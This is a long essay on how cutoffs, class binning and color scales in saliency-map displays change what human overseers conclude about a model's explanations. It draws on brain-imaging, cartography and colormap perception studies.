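The participants were laypeople with little or unknown background in AI, and Zhao and colleagues say machine-learning researchers might judge differently. Participants saw nine settings side by side, while an overseer normally sees one. They were asked whether a map fits an object, which is only one step toward judging a model.

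### Overlap scores inherit the cutoff

The overlap score in this experiment also depends on a cutoff, because the continuous map has to be turned into a mask before it can be compared with the object's outline. Zhao and colleagues used the midpoint rule to set the cutoff. They acknowledge that this choice can be critical for the exact values, but think it has less influence on how maps rank and still less on their three broad groups.

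Suppose an object covers the four patches that score 40, 12, 9 and 8. A cutoff at half the maximum keeps only one of them, so the overlap is one patch out of four, or 0.25. A cutoff of 7 keeps exactly those four patches and gives an overlap of 1. A cutoff of 2.5 keeps ten patches, four of them on the object, and gives 0.4. Someone who reads only the overlap score could think these were three explanations of very different quality.

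Nunnari, Kadir and Sonntag (2021), in *On the overlap between Grad-CAM saliency maps and explainable visual features*, measured how the cutoff changes the overlap between saliency maps and the areas dermatologists marked on 1,963 photographs of skin lesions. The dermatologists had marked up to five visual signs in each photograph, such as streaks or a pigment network. The researchers made Grad-CAM maps from two models, VGG16 and ResNet50, and cut every map at eleven levels from 0.0 to 1.0. The cutoff with the highest average overlap ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the sign and the model. For the pigment network sign it was 0.5 with VGG16 and 0.3 with ResNet50, and for the negative network sign it was 0.4 with VGG16 and 0.6 with ResNet50.

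For one melanoma, the choice of cutoff changed how the VGG16 and ResNet50 maps compared. At a cutoff of 0.3, their overlaps with the marked signs were nearly tied, at 0.189 for VGG16 and 0.174 for ResNet50. At 0.6, the scores were 0.243 and 0.127, so VGG16 looked almost twice as good. At 0.9, the VGG16 map scored 0.059, slightly worse than the 0.064 for a mask covering the entire photograph.

Overlap was low at every cutoff, with no sign averaging more than 0.141 even at the best setting. Because nobody can work out the best cutoff for a dataset in advance, Nunnari and colleagues suggest letting dermatologists adjust it. Like the slider for clipping, an adjustable cutoff could simply confirm what a doctor already believes.

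The cutoff can also change which attribution method appears best. *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Aksoy, 2025) compared seven methods on 500 skin images and reported their overlap with the lesion at three cutoffs. LIME ranked fourth at 0.3, second at 0.5 and first at 0.7. Its overlap was 0.1565 at every cutoff, and it rose in the ranking because the other methods' scores fell. XRAI's, for example, dropped from 0.278 to 0.148. LIME's constant score suggests that its maps were nearly binary before the cutoff was applied.

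The score of plain Integrated Gradients at one cutoff differs from its score across all cutoffs by more than 200 percentage points. Aksoy describes this as a change in rankings, but the method came last at all three cutoffs. LIME's change in rank is better evidence for Aksoy's broader claim that the cutoff can change rankings, although the lead it gained at 0.7 was small.

Aksoy proposes measuring overlap at 19 cutoffs and combining the results, which ranks XRAI first and LIME second. This removes the temptation to report only a favorable cutoff. But it weights all cutoffs equally, including ones no display would use, and an overseer still sees the map at a single cutoff.

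Some measures need no cutoff, such as the share of the attribution that falls inside the marked region, which *SVD-Fusion CAM* also reports. For the invented object above, this share is 69 percent, regardless of what the display hides. A large object would collect a large share by chance, so the researchers divide this share by the fraction of the image the object covers. The object here covers four of twelve patches, or a third of the image, so the result is about 2.1, roughly twice what a uniform map would get.

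The name of a published score often omits the cutoff. *From Formulas to Protocols* (2026), an analysis of measures for comparing image masks, notes that the same name can refer to the score at a single cutoff, the best score over many cutoffs, or their average. The best score describes a map at its ideal cutoff, which a reader with a fixed display will rarely see.

### Fading weak results instead of hiding them

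Brain researchers have argued about the same choice for years. Functional MRI produces a statistic for each of many thousands of small volumes of the brain, which measures the strength of the evidence that the volume responds to a task. Figures have traditionally shown only the volumes that pass a strict cutoff and left the rest blank.

Researchers first used these cutoffs to guard against noise. Among thousands of tests, some will look positive by chance, so researchers adjust the cutoff to limit the risk of even one false positive, often to 5 percent. In a well-known 2009 study, Bennett and colleagues scanned a dead salmon and found clusters of apparent brain activity, which disappeared when they adjusted the cutoff.

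Taylor, Reynolds and colleagues (2023), in *Highlight Results, Don't Hide Them*, argue that blanking out weak results causes problems, including selection bias and findings that seem impossible to reproduce. They would keep the cutoff but still show the results below it. Regions above the cutoff would appear in full color with an outline, and weaker regions would fade as the statistic falls.

Their main evidence comes from a project in which about 70 teams analyzed the same brain scans and answered nine yes-or-no questions about them. The teams disagreed on most of the questions. Many people have cited the project as proof that brain imaging is unreliable, but the maps behind the answers were much more alike than the answers. Many teams had found similar patterns at different strengths, and the cutoff left the same region colored on some maps and empty on others.

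*Go Figure* (Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) shows how a cutoff can hide low scores, using maps from nine teams. With a hard cutoff, three of the maps look nearly empty. When low scores are faded instead of hidden, two of those three resemble most of the others, but the third is still weak almost everywhere, so fading doesn't simply make all results look alike.

Researchers also tested how stable the pictures are by starting with 47 people, removing one person at a time and repeating the analysis. In one case, dropping a single person reduced the number of clusters above the cutoff by 25 percent, and in another it increased the number by 18 percent. One cluster disappeared and then came back, while the faded maps barely changed.

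In a third example, a hard cutoff left one cluster on the right side of the brain, suggesting that only that side responded. Fading revealed a weaker response on the left too. The researchers then made three other maps that a hard cutoff would reduce to exactly the same picture, including one that was probably just noise. The single visible patch among the twelve is ambiguous in the same way.

This is good evidence that hard cutoffs discard useful information and are sensitive to small changes. However, part of the contrast comes from how Taylor and colleagues compared the maps. They used cluster overlap for the hard-cutoff maps and correlation for the complete maps, and correlation ignores differences in overall strength, which are what separated many of the teams. More importantly for display design, none of these examples included a test of what readers conclude from a faded map.

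*Go Figure* also answers objections from the researchers' colleagues. The most serious is that strict cutoffs are rigorous and that showing anything weaker will spread false findings. Taylor and colleagues reply that the same regions remain highlighted and that the exact limit is only a convention, so it makes little sense to hide a cluster with an error rate of 5.01 percent. This reply works for a paper's formal claims but is less convincing for a casual reader, who may see faint color in the region they were hoping for and count it as support.

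The dead salmon study shows why uncorrected brain-imaging results need a filter, but it also supports showing weak results. Its only figure showed the clusters before correction, and only the text reported that none remained afterwards. Many readers concluded that the study had discredited brain imaging, when its message was to apply the correction. Taylor and colleagues scanned another dead fish and faded the weak results instead of hiding them, and the scattered pattern made it obvious that the whole picture was noise. If one cluster had happened to survive a hard cutoff, the display would have hidden that pattern.

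Some colleagues objected that extra regions complicate the story, and readers do like a crisp picture. In *MorphoSHAP*, Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026) asked 43 people to choose the most interpretable of several displays for the same prediction. Participants chose one built from distinct shapes in 60.1 percent of trials and Grad-CAM in 15.2 percent. But when they had to guess the object from the parts of the image that an explanation left visible, they were right 91.7 percent of the time with Grad-CAM and 89.7 percent with the shapes. The two displays came from different attribution methods, so the study does not isolate the effect of sharp edges, but it does show that people can prefer a display without performing better with it.

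The argument for strict cutoffs is much weaker for saliency maps than for brain scans. The brain researchers' cutoff limits a known risk of error, but a cutoff at half the maximum attribution score does not, because attribution scores do not measure reliability. To filter out noise, a designer would need to measure how much the scores vary, for example over repeated runs, and base the cutoff on that.

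Reducing clutter is a better reason to hide low scores. The ophthalmologists who compared maps for Sundararajan and colleagues disliked displays that added regions they considered irrelevant. Fading low scores may be a reasonable compromise, and a heatmap with p0 at zero already comes close to this. An outline at the chosen cutoff would show readers which regions fall below it.

Fading can still hide a lot. In *Go Figure*, opacity drops with the square of the statistic. If the same rule were applied to the twelve patches with a cutoff of 20, the patch that scores 12 would have 36 percent opacity, the two that score 6 would have 9 percent, and the weakest would be invisible. Most of the eleven patches below the cutoff would be very hard to see. A gentler fade would show more of them but add clutter.

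Clinicians raised a more practical objection, that they need definite regions. Taylor and colleagues answer that clinicians should see the evidence before someone else applies a cutoff to it. A surgical team that needs a sharp boundary can still derive one from the faded map, but no one can recover the hidden values from a mask.

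## Grouping scores into classes

A cutoff divides scores into visible and hidden. Binning can keep every score visible with only a few colors for the reader to tell apart, but it hides any difference between scores in the same class and makes even nearly equal scores look different when a class limit falls between them.

Most of the research on binning comes from cartography. A choropleth map shades each region, such as a state or county, by the class its value falls in, and cartographers have argued for decades about how to choose the classes. Anyone who bins attribution scores must also decide how many classes to use and where to put the limits between them.

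### Three ways to set the limits

Foster (2019), in *Statistical Mapping (Enumeration, Normalization, Classification)*, describes eight common methods, of which three come up most often below.

The equal-interval method divides the range of scores into classes of the same width. The scores of the twelve patches run from 1 to 40, so four classes would each be 9.75 wide, with limits at 10.75, 20.5 and 30.25.

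Quantiles put the same number of values in each class. With twelve patches and four classes, the top three patches go in the highest class, the next three in the second highest, and so on.

Natural breaks group values that lie close together. A mapmaker can look for gaps in a chart of the values and place the limits there, but Foster calls this subjective because two mapmakers may choose different limits. Mapping software usually relies on an algorithm associated with the cartographer George Jenks. For any proposed set of classes, the algorithm takes the mean of each class, squares the distance between each value and the mean of its class, and adds up the results:

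total = Σ (x − m)², where x is a value and m is the mean of its class

The best limits give the smallest total. The ranked list of twelve scores can be cut into four classes in 165 ways. The best cut produces the classes {40}, {12, 9, 8}, {6, 6, 5, 4, 4} and {3, 2, 1}, which contribute 0, 8.7, 4 and 2, for a total of 14.7.

The three methods sort the same twelve scores like this:

| Method | Highest class | Second class | Third class | Lowest class | Top two classes together |
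|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal intervals | 40 | Empty | 12 | 9, 8, 6, 6, 5, 4, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1 patch, 40 percent |
| Natural breaks | 40 | 12, 9, 8 | 6, 6, 5, 4, 4 | 3, 2, 1 | 4 patches, 69 percent |
| Quantiles | 40, 12, 9 | 8, 6, 6 | 5, 4, 4 | 3, 2, 1 | 6 patches, 81 percent |

An overseer who takes the two strongest colors to be the model's evidence would see one patch, four patches or half the picture, depending on the method. Equal intervals make the explanation look most localized and give ten patches the same color, although the highest of them scores nine times as much as the lowest. Quantiles make the explanation look spread out, and they give the patch that scores 9 the same color as the one that scores 40 but a different color from the one that scores 8. By Jenks's measure, the equal intervals have a total of 57.6 and the quantiles 590. Almost all of the quantiles' total comes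 from the class that contains 40, 12 and 9.

The number of classes also affects how scores are grouped. With five equal intervals instead of four, the upper limit of the lowest class drops to 8.8, so the patch that scores 9 is no longer in that class.

The grouping method can change what a map appears to show. PRB (2002), a US population research organization, mapped the Hispanic share of each state's population in 2000. With four equal intervals, so many states fell into the lowest class that the share seemed about the same everywhere except in California, New Mexico, Texas and a few others. With quantiles, New York, Florida, Illinois, New Jersey and Connecticut seemed to have about the same share as the southwestern states.

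The equal-interval and quantile maps both give false impressions. Hispanics made up 9 percent of the population in Utah and Connecticut and more than 30 percent in Texas and California. Utah is in the lowest class on the equal-interval map but shares the highest class with Texas on the quantile map. A few extreme values, especially New Mexico's 42 percent, make the equal intervals so wide that most states fall into one of them. PRB considered natural breaks more accurate for these data, and also suggested using 12 classes or giving the extreme states their own symbol. Saliency maps with long-tailed scores are prone to the same problem.

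### Which classes readers interpret best

In *Evaluation of methods for classifying epidemiological data on choropleth maps in series*, Brewer and Pickle (2002) found that readers did not do best with natural breaks, even though natural breaks fit the values most closely. They gave 56 people nine series of US mortality maps, drawn with seven classing methods, and asked about single regions, groups of regions, whole maps and differences between maps.

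Readers did best with quantiles and with minimum boundary error, a method designed to put neighboring regions with very different values in different classes. Natural breaks and a version of equal intervals came next, but readers were less than 70 percent as accurate with them as with quantiles. Brewer and Pickle concluded that careful optimization offered no benefit over the simpler quantile method for general map reading.

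In *Current practices in spatial analysis of cancer data*, Bell, Hoskins, Pickle and colleagues (2006) limit this advice to certain kinds of data. They recommend quantiles for adjusted death rates, which are meaningful only relative to other rates adjusted in the same way. They find equal intervals useful for quantities in familiar units, such as packs of cigarettes smoked per day. A normalized attribution score is more like an adjusted death rate, since few people know what 0.3 means on its own. But an overseer often needs to know how much more one region contributed than another, and quantiles preserve only the order.

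*Visualising population distribution with choropleth maps* (Snyman and Coetzee, 2025) found a much smaller difference. In the study, 107 South African students used 48 population maps of four municipalities to find sparsely populated areas, choose sites for new public service centers and identify misplaced ones. They clicked on correct locations 92 percent of the time with quantiles, 91 percent with natural breaks, 89 percent with a geometric method and 87 percent with a logarithmic one. The best method also depended on the municipality. In Tshwane, students did better with natural breaks (94 percent) than with quantiles (90 percent), while in Buffalo City they did better with quantiles (93 percent) than with natural breaks (86 percent).

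Snyman and Coetzee did not test equal intervals, because their data were so skewed that they expected the method to work badly. They also judged the clicks by eye, and in the example they give, a click was correct if it landed on a cluster of dark blue areas. If they graded every map this way, a student who followed a misleading map to the wrong place would still have scored a point. The study would then have measured how well students followed the colors, which is weak evidence about which method represents the data best. Together, the two studies suggest that quantiles are easy to read, but they differ on how much worse natural breaks are.

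Brewer and Pickle also found that readers compared maps in a series about 28 percent more accurately when the legends matched, so that each color stood for the same range of values on every map. This result is more useful for oversight than their other one. Bell and colleagues therefore advise using the same classes throughout a series. For maps of change over time, mapmakers usually take the class limits from the middle of the period.

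Without matched legends, readers can misjudge which of two maps shows higher values and not notice. For *Empirical Studies on the Visual Perception of Spatial Patterns in Choropleth Maps*, Schiewe (2019) recruited 260 people through a German news agency and a news website, 43 percent of whom described themselves as experts in maps. He showed them two maps side by side and asked which had the higher values on average. When the maps had no legends, participants couldn't know the answer, because the same color might stand for different values on each map, but 93 percent chose the map that looked darker overall and only 4 percent answered "don't know".

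Schiewe then added legends, which showed that the two maps had different class limits. He still counted "don't know" as the correct answer, and 9 to 17 percent gave it, depending on the number of classes. The darker map was chosen by 44 to 51 percent. The self-described experts did only a little better, with 12 to 18 percent correct. "Don't know" is a strict standard, since a patient reader could work out a rough answer from the two legends. But so many people chose the darker map that most of them probably never compared the limits.

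An overseer comparing two explanations has the same problem whenever the software computes new classes for each image. Two patches with the same color may have very different scores, and Schiewe's results suggest that most readers would miss this even with the class limits printed beside each picture.

### The dispute over unclassed maps

A mapmaker can also give every value its own shade instead of grouping values into classes. In 1973, the geographer Waldo Tobler showed how to do this with a plotter that drew crossed lines, closer together for higher values. Kelly's *Review of Unclassed Choropleth Mapping* recounts the argument that followed. Many cartographers considered grouping values a central part of their work, and unclassed maps never became common.

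The dispute led to some early experiments. In 1979, Michael Peterson found that people understood the values of individual areas better on an unclassed map than on a classed one. That year, Jean-Claude Müller also found that readers could mentally sort the shades of an unclassed map into low, medium and high, which suggests they can do their own grouping. Michael Dobson objected that unclassed maps overload readers with information, and argued that a classed map communicates more simply and efficiently. He also thought Müller should have tested how well people remember a map.

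Kelly favors unclassed maps. He concedes that people cannot reliably tell similar shades apart, but calls this error minor compared with the error that classes introduce. This is probably true of the values on the map, but less obviously true of the conclusions readers draw, which Kelly does not test.

He does show that software can group values even when the user asks it not to. He mapped a vote share for Nebraska's 93 counties, which all had different values. Set to its maximum of 999 classes, the mapping program QGIS used 81 colors. ArcMap, set to 1,000, used only 43. The "unclassed" option in a third program, ArcGIS Pro, also gave several areas the same color.

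Under Kelly's rule, the number of shades a map needs is the range of its values divided by the smallest difference between two unequal values. The twelve patches need 39 shades, which any screen can display. A saliency map of a million pixels may need far more than the 256 brightness levels of a standard screen, so even a "continuous" heatmap is binned, though too finely for a reader to notice. A color scale that passes through several distinct hues can also create visible classes that nobody defined.

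*Evaluating the Impact of Binning 2D Scalar Fields* (Padilla, Quinan and colleagues, 2017) compared classed and continuous displays using a gray terrain map in which lighter shades meant higher ground. A terrain map resembles a saliency map more closely than a county map does, because elevation varies smoothly from point to point, as scores do in an enlarged Grad-CAM map. About 500 online workers, in five groups of roughly 100, completed the same 12 tasks. One group saw continuous shading, and the others saw classes 10, 20, 30 or 40 meters wide.

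The widest classes, at 40 meters, helped people find the highest point on the map. Their clicks missed its height by an average of roughly 14 meters, compared with 21 meters on the continuous map (3.25 and 4.93 points on a 100-point scale). Padilla and colleagues suggest that the wide classes made the summit stand out. The effect was small, with display type accounting for about 2 percent of the variation in errors. Only the difference between the 40-meter classes and the continuous map was significant.

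Classes also helped people read values. After choosing the point they thought steepest, participants reported the elevations on either side of it. For the lower elevation, they were off by an average of 135 meters with the continuous map, 94 meters with 30-meter classes and 86 meters with 40-meter classes. This is probably because a reader can find one of eleven grays in a legend more easily than a point on a smooth gradient. All three errors are large for terrain that ranged only from 75 to 510 meters.

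Comparing averages produced the opposite result. When people were asked which of two boxes had the higher average elevation, 86 percent of those with the continuous map answered correctly, but only 63 percent of those with 40-meter classes did. Padilla and colleagues write that continuous shading never had a clear advantage in accuracy, but this is true only because at least one set of classes did about as well in every task. A designer who happened to choose the 40-meter classes would have made readers considerably less accurate at this task.

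Accuracy was highest with the 30-meter classes, at 87 percent, so it did not fall steadily as the classes widened. The task used only one pair of boxes, and the 40-meter class limits may have hidden the difference between those two. If so, the result is a reason for caution about where the limits fall as much as about how wide the classes are, and a designer would have trouble predicting which regions of a new map would be affected.

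Several other tasks showed no effect of classes on accuracy. Some were hard with or without classes. When asked which box contained the steepest point, 62 percent of people chose the wrong one, and many seemed to assume that the steepest ground must be near a peak. People were faster with the continuous map in many tasks, contrary to Dobson's claim that unclassed maps slow readers down. Finding the highest point took them an average of 11 seconds with the continuous map and 14 with classes.

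After each task, participants rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The ratings differed significantly in only four of the 12 tasks and in no consistent direction, so crisp classes did not consistently make people surer of their answers. People looking for a point at 275 meters were more confident with 30- and 40-meter classes than with 10-meter ones. When they compared the highest points in two boxes, confidence was lowest with 40-meter classes, at 3.98 compared with 4.99 for the continuous map, although accuracy did not differ significantly. Participants rated confidence in their own answers, so the ratings are only indirect evidence of how certain the map itself looked.

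### How mapmakers choose classes in practice

Professional mapmakers often choose classes without weighing evidence of this kind. Narechania, Endert and Andris (2025), in *Cartographers in Cubicles*, interviewed 16 mapmakers from 13 government bodies and nonprofit organizations, most of them in the United States. Twelve said they always look at the data before making a map, while the other four did so only sometimes or never.

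Mapmakers make many of these choices out of habit or by accepting the software's default. One told the interviewers, "I just use the ArcGIS default", which is natural breaks with five classes. Another's organization always uses a method based on standard deviations. A third reuses the same method in a yearly report, regardless of the new data. One said the choice can depend on mood, because on some days the aim is just to finish the map.

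Some mapmakers adjust class limits by hand, sometimes for good reasons. Many prefer round numbers, which readers find easier to understand. One merges any class containing a single district into the next class to make the map look more even. On a saliency map, the same adjustment would hide a single patch that outscores all the others. Another mapmaker recalled a client who wanted the limits changed so that certain districts would turn bright red and look like a problem. The mapmaker resisted, and said that clients usually give in. A company that prepares explanations of its own model may have nobody to resist such requests.

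Two of the 16 preferred to leave data unclassed. One wanted to avoid adding bias, and the other worried that classes may amplify errors in the data. The second concern applies to attribution scores too. A patch whose score lies near a class limit may change color when the score varies slightly between runs, while on a continuous scale its shade would barely change.

Five was the most common number of classes in the interviews. *Exploropleth* (Narechania, Endert and Andris, 2025), by the same researchers, reports that mapping software often defaults to between four and six classes, and that half of the published maps in a 1995 survey had five. It also cites a 1982 finding that readers tend to reduce even a detailed map to high, medium and low. If this is true of saliency maps, readers will forget most of the distinctions in a heatmap, and classes at least let the designer decide, well or badly,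 where "high" begins.

Exploropleth is a free tool that draws the same data with sixteen methods side by side. The experts who tried it thought it would lead mapmakers to choose more carefully and help readers understand how much the method matters. The researchers did not measure either effect. The tool would also make it easier for a mapmaker who wants a district to appear red to find a method that colors it that way.

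*OSCAR* (Setlur, Correll and Battersby, 2022) describes software that chooses class limits with a familiar meaning, such as the salary brackets that surveys commonly use. The study's 120 online participants preferred these classes to the defaults of Tableau, a popular charting program, and disliked limits with decimals. The study measured preference, not accuracy. Attribution scores also have no familiar brackets. A designer could round a limit from 0.74 to 0.75, but the new limit would be no more meaningful and might look like an established standard.

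### Which questions about a model suit classes

Participants in these studies didn't judge AI systems, so the results apply to explanations only if the tasks are similar. The closest test on saliency maps is Zhao and colleagues' experiment with contour lines, in which participants judged whether a map fit an object rather than finding a peak or comparing averages.

Some of an overseer's questions require finding a peak. A doctor may want to know which part of an X-ray counted most toward the diagnosis, or a developer may want to check whether the strongest evidence lies on the animal or on the grass behind it. Padilla and colleagues' results suggest that a few distinct classes could help a little with this. But their classes all had the same width, so anyone who clicked in the top class was within 40 meters of the summit. Quantile classes vary in width. Among the twelve patches, the highest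 quantile class runs from 9 to 40, so a reader who picks a patch from it may choose one with less than a quarter of the top score. For finding a peak, the evidence favors equal intervals, or natural breaks when the top value stands alone.

Small regions are also easier to miss. In another of Schiewe's tasks, people had to find the two regions with the highest value, one large and one small. With a legend, 14 to 26 percent missed the small one, depending on the map, and 4 to 7 percent missed the large one. LIME's superpixels vary in size, so an overseer could overlook a small one with a high score even if the display puts it in the correct class.

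Other questions require comparing averages or totals. An auditor may ask whether a model relied more on a skin lesion or on the skin around it, or more on the left lung than on the right. The auditor then has to combine many colors, and grouping the scores into classes has already removed the differences between scores that share a color.

Suppose region A consists of patches that score 40 and 6, and region B of patches that score 12 and 9. Their averages are 23 and 10.5, so the model relied on A more than twice as much. Quantiles put both of B's patches but only one of A's in the highest class, so B looks stronger. Natural breaks put A's patches in the highest and third-highest classes and both of B's in the second-highest, so the regions look about equal. Equal intervals put A's patches in the highest and lowest classes and B's in the third-highest and lowest, so A correctly looks stronger.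 But equal intervals can hide differences between other regions. They give the same color to a region with scores of 9 and 8 and one with scores of 2 and 1.

A continuous heatmap avoids this loss, but people don't average shades very accurately either. When Padilla and colleagues asked people to estimate the average elevation of a box as a number, they were off by about 100 meters with every display. Software can add up the scores in each region exactly, so an overseer with this kind of question would do better with two printed totals than with any coloring.

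Quantiles may be least suited to judging how concentrated an explanation is. Foster says that a quantile map will "always produce distinguishable patterns", because every class has the same number of members. That is convenient for a map of death rates, where readers want to see which counties rank high, but an overseer reading an explanation may need to find out whether there is a pattern at all.

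With the nearly uniform scores between 8 and 9, quantiles would still put three patches in the darkest class and three in the palest. Equal intervals and natural breaks would also show a pattern if the software computed them from the image's own range. A designer can avoid this with equal intervals by starting them at zero, which puts all twelve patches in the top class and gives them the same color. This doesn't work for quantiles, which use only the order of the scores.

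Classes that each hold the same number of patches can also place scores close to zero in the highest class. Suppose twelve patches are split into four classes of three. If one patch scored 40 and the other eleven scored between 0.01 and 0.11, the highest class would contain the dominant patch and two others that contributed almost nothing. All three would look equally important to a reader. Which two patches join the first might depend on noise, because tiny changes can reorder scores that are nearly equal. In methods like Grad-CAM, which remove negative scores, many patches can score exactly zero. If nine of the twelve did, the software would have to leave some classes empty or give different colors to patches with the same score.

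Computing classes separately for each image hides how weak an explanation is, as separate scaling does. The second photograph described earlier, whose scores are one hundredth of the first's, would get the same classes as the first under all three methods. If the first photograph's class limits were applied to the second, all twelve of the second's patches would fall into the lowest class.

Matched limits can still leave false boundaries. The first photograph's highest quantile limit lies between 8 and 9, so it could split the nearly uniform explanation in two. The same photograph's natural breaks have no limit in that range and would give all twelve patches one color. A designer who takes limits from a reference set of images should therefore check whether any fall where many scores cluster. The same question applies to the activation ranges on feature pages, which sort examples by how strongly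 a feature responded.

A better legend can also help. *Choropleth Map Design for Cancer Incidence, Part 2* suggests listing how many regions each class contains. With equal intervals, the legend would show 1, 0, 1 and 10 patches, but with quantiles the list would be useless because the counts are equal by design. For attribution scores, listing each class's range and share of the total would be more useful. The quantile classes of the twelve patches hold 61, 20, 13 and 6 percent of the total, and a range of 9 to 40 beside the top color would show that very different scores share it. *Health Atlas*, an online tool for mapping neighborhood health data, uses a histogram of the values as its legend, and pointing at an area on the map marks its place in the distribution. An overseer could use the same display to see whether a dark patch scores far above the others or barely falls in the top class.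 But most of Schiewe's readers overlooked class limits printed next to the maps, so even a good legend is a poor substitute for using the same limits in every picture.

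## Color scales and the boundaries they create

A color scale can make scores appear to fall into classes even when its designer didn't intend any. On a scale that runs from blue through green and yellow to red, the color changes continuously, but most people see separate bands of color. A reader may then mistake the boundary between yellow and red for a sudden jump in the scores.

### Uniform steps and ordered lightness

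Designers usually try to avoid this with a perceptually uniform scale, on which equal steps in score look like equal steps in color. To test a scale, they place its colors in a color space such as CIELAB, a coordinate system in which the distance between two colors, written ΔE, approximates how different they look. The scale's speed at any point is the distance between two neighboring colors divided by the distance between their positions on the scale:

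speed = ΔE / (t₂ − t₁), where t₁ and t₂ are neighboring positions

*Beyond the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Duan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses speed to define two common measures of a color scale. The average speed is the scale's discriminative power, meaning how well a reader can tell neighboring scores apart. The variance of the speed measures uniformity, with lower variance meaning a more uniform scale. A small difference in score looks large where the speed is high, and a real difference can disappear where it is low.

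Even on a uniform scale, a reader may not know which of two colors stands for the higher score. Differences in lightness can make the order clear. *CMasher* (2020), which presents a set of color scales for scientific plots, describes a good scale as one that changes evenly in lightness and saturation and mostly keeps to one hue. Readers can rank the values on such a scale without a legend, and the picture often remains readable when converted to gray.

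Viridis, a common default in Python plotting software, uses several hues but gets steadily lighter, from dark purple through blue and green to bright yellow. Jet, a rainbow scale that was once Matlab's default, runs from dark blue through cyan, yellow and red to dark red. It is lightest in the middle, so the highest and lowest scores both look dark in grayscale.

### How a smooth scale breaks into named colors

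Reda, in *Rainbow Colormaps*, proposes a way to calculate how strongly a continuous scale breaks into separate colors:

1. Take 100 evenly spaced colors from the scale.
2. Merge neighboring colors that people tend to call by the same name, according to data on how people name colors.
3. Stop when neighboring groups have more than a 60 percent chance of getting different names. The remaining groups are the scale's color categories.
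4. Multiply the number of categories by the average ΔE distance between them.

| Color scale | Color categories | Average distance between them | Categorization score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jet | 6 | 132.2 | 793.2 |
| Blue-orange | 6 | 83.3 | 499.8 |
| Viridis | 4 | 102.3 | 409.2 |
| Single-hue blue | 2 | 74.2 | 148.4 |

A perceptually uniform color scale can still create categories. Viridis and blue-orange are both uniform, but viridis has four categories and blue-orange has as many as jet, though blue-orange's are less distinct. Reda chose the 60 percent limit by hand, so a different limit would change the exact scores.

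In *Examining Implicit Discretization in Spectral Schemes*, Quinan, Padilla and colleagues (2019) checked whether people see such bands. They asked 62 participants, recruited at a university, to count and then mark the color categories or boundaries in twelve pictures. The pictures showed an even ramp from low to high, a circular gradient and the terrain of the island of Hawaii, each in gray and in three rainbow scales. The analysis left out six people who had marked unusually many boundaries.

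With each rainbow scale, participants marked boundaries in much the same places, and the bands between them varied in width. Their marks on the gray pictures were more evenly spread. The Kindlmann rainbow scale gets lighter at a steady rate, but participants saw bands in it too. Many boundaries fell where the scale's lightness, hue or colorfulness changed abruptly, although some abrupt changes produced no boundary. Participants were asked to look for boundaries, so they probably noticed more of them than an ordinary reader would.

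The boundaries also moved when the data changed, even between the ramp and the circular gradient, and Quinan and colleagues could not explain why. To someone comparing two heatmaps, red may therefore seem to begin at a different score in each, even if both use the same color scale and limits.

### What colorful scales help people notice

Reda ran three online experiments to test what these bands reveal and hide. The pictures showed artificial data, with small bean-shaped ripples over a broad pattern of high and low areas.

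In the first experiment, participants saw six pictures at a time and had to click the one that didn't belong. Four were random variations on one pattern. Another, the global target, had its high and low areas in slightly different places. The last, the local target, kept the broad pattern, but one of its three beans had a different shape or angle. Reda had adjusted both targets in earlier tests with viridis so that people would find either one about 58 percent of the time when it appeared without the other.

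Reda recruited 70 people through Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, and analyzed the answers of 68. Each judged 36 sets of pictures, nine in each of four color scales. They found one of the two targets in about 69 percent of trials and did better with the colorful scales.

The color scale strongly affected which target participants found. In successful trials, they chose the global target 50.2 percent of the time with single-hue blue, 59.6 percent with viridis, 77.8 percent with blue-orange and 87.2 percent with jet. The colorful scales drew participants' attention to the overall structure and away from small local variation, and the effect grew with the categorization score.

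The four scales also differ in lightness, which could have produced the same result. Reda tested 70 more people with three versions of cubehelix, a scale that gets steadily lighter while its hue rotates. All three had about the same lightness, but their hues made 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 turns. Participants chose the global target in about half of successful trials with 0.5 turns, 69 percent with 1.5 and 78.7 percent with 2.5. This makes color categories a much more likely cause than lightness.

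Participants could click only one picture, so the experiments show which difference stood out more. Someone who chose the global target may have seen the local one too. Participants also compared six pictures, while an overseer often looks at only one.

The results probably apply best when an overseer compares heatmaps. Suppose a developer retrains a model that reads chest X-rays and wants to know whether it has shifted from relying on the lungs to relying on the edge of the image. A colorful scale should make that shift easier to see, but it could also hide a small change within one lung, which might matter more to a radiologist.

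### The case against rainbows

Quinan and colleagues summarize three common objections to rainbow scales. Hues have no natural order, so readers can't rank them without a legend. The borders between hues look like features of the data. And some rainbow scales have stretches where lightness hardly changes, which can hide small differences.

The best-known medical evidence comes from *Evaluation of Artery Visualizations for Heart Disease Diagnosis* (Borkin, Gajos and colleagues, 2011). In this study, 21 Harvard medical students tried to find every region of low shear stress in pictures of coronary arteries. Shear stress is the friction of blood against the artery wall, and dangerous deposits tend to form where it is low. Each student saw both flat diagrams and rotatable 3D models, but in only one color scale, either a rainbow or a diverging scale from red to black.

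Students using the diverging scale found about 47 percent more of the regions in the flat diagrams than students using the rainbow scale, and about 82 percent more in the 3D models. Across both scales, students marked a healthy region by mistake only six times in the entire study, so the errors with the rainbow scale were mainly missed regions. With the flat diagrams, students using the rainbow scale were faster, averaging 47 seconds per picture instead of 65.

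The students did not notice that the rainbow scale had hurt their performance. Their ratings of how confident they were that they had found all the regions did not differ significantly between the two scales. In interviews before the experiment, nine of ten doctors and researchers had preferred the rainbow, mostly because they were used to it. An overseer's confidence or preference is therefore a poor guide to which color scale works.

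This is good evidence against one rainbow scale for one clinical task, but the two scales differed in more than the number of hues. Borkin and colleagues designed the diverging scale to highlight the important regions in red. Its midpoint also lay near the boundary between low and normal stress, so the main color change had medical meaning. Attribution scores have no such boundary, except at zero when a method produces both positive and negative scores.

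### Why the experiments disagree

Reda attributes much of the conflict to differences in task, and two earlier studies support this. In *Graphical Perception of Continuous Quantitative Maps*, Reda, Nalawade and Ansah-Koi (2018) tested nine color scales on artificial terrain maps. People found points at a given elevation most accurately with the rainbow scale, but they did best with diverging scales when recognizing patterns in terrain with a lot of fine variation.

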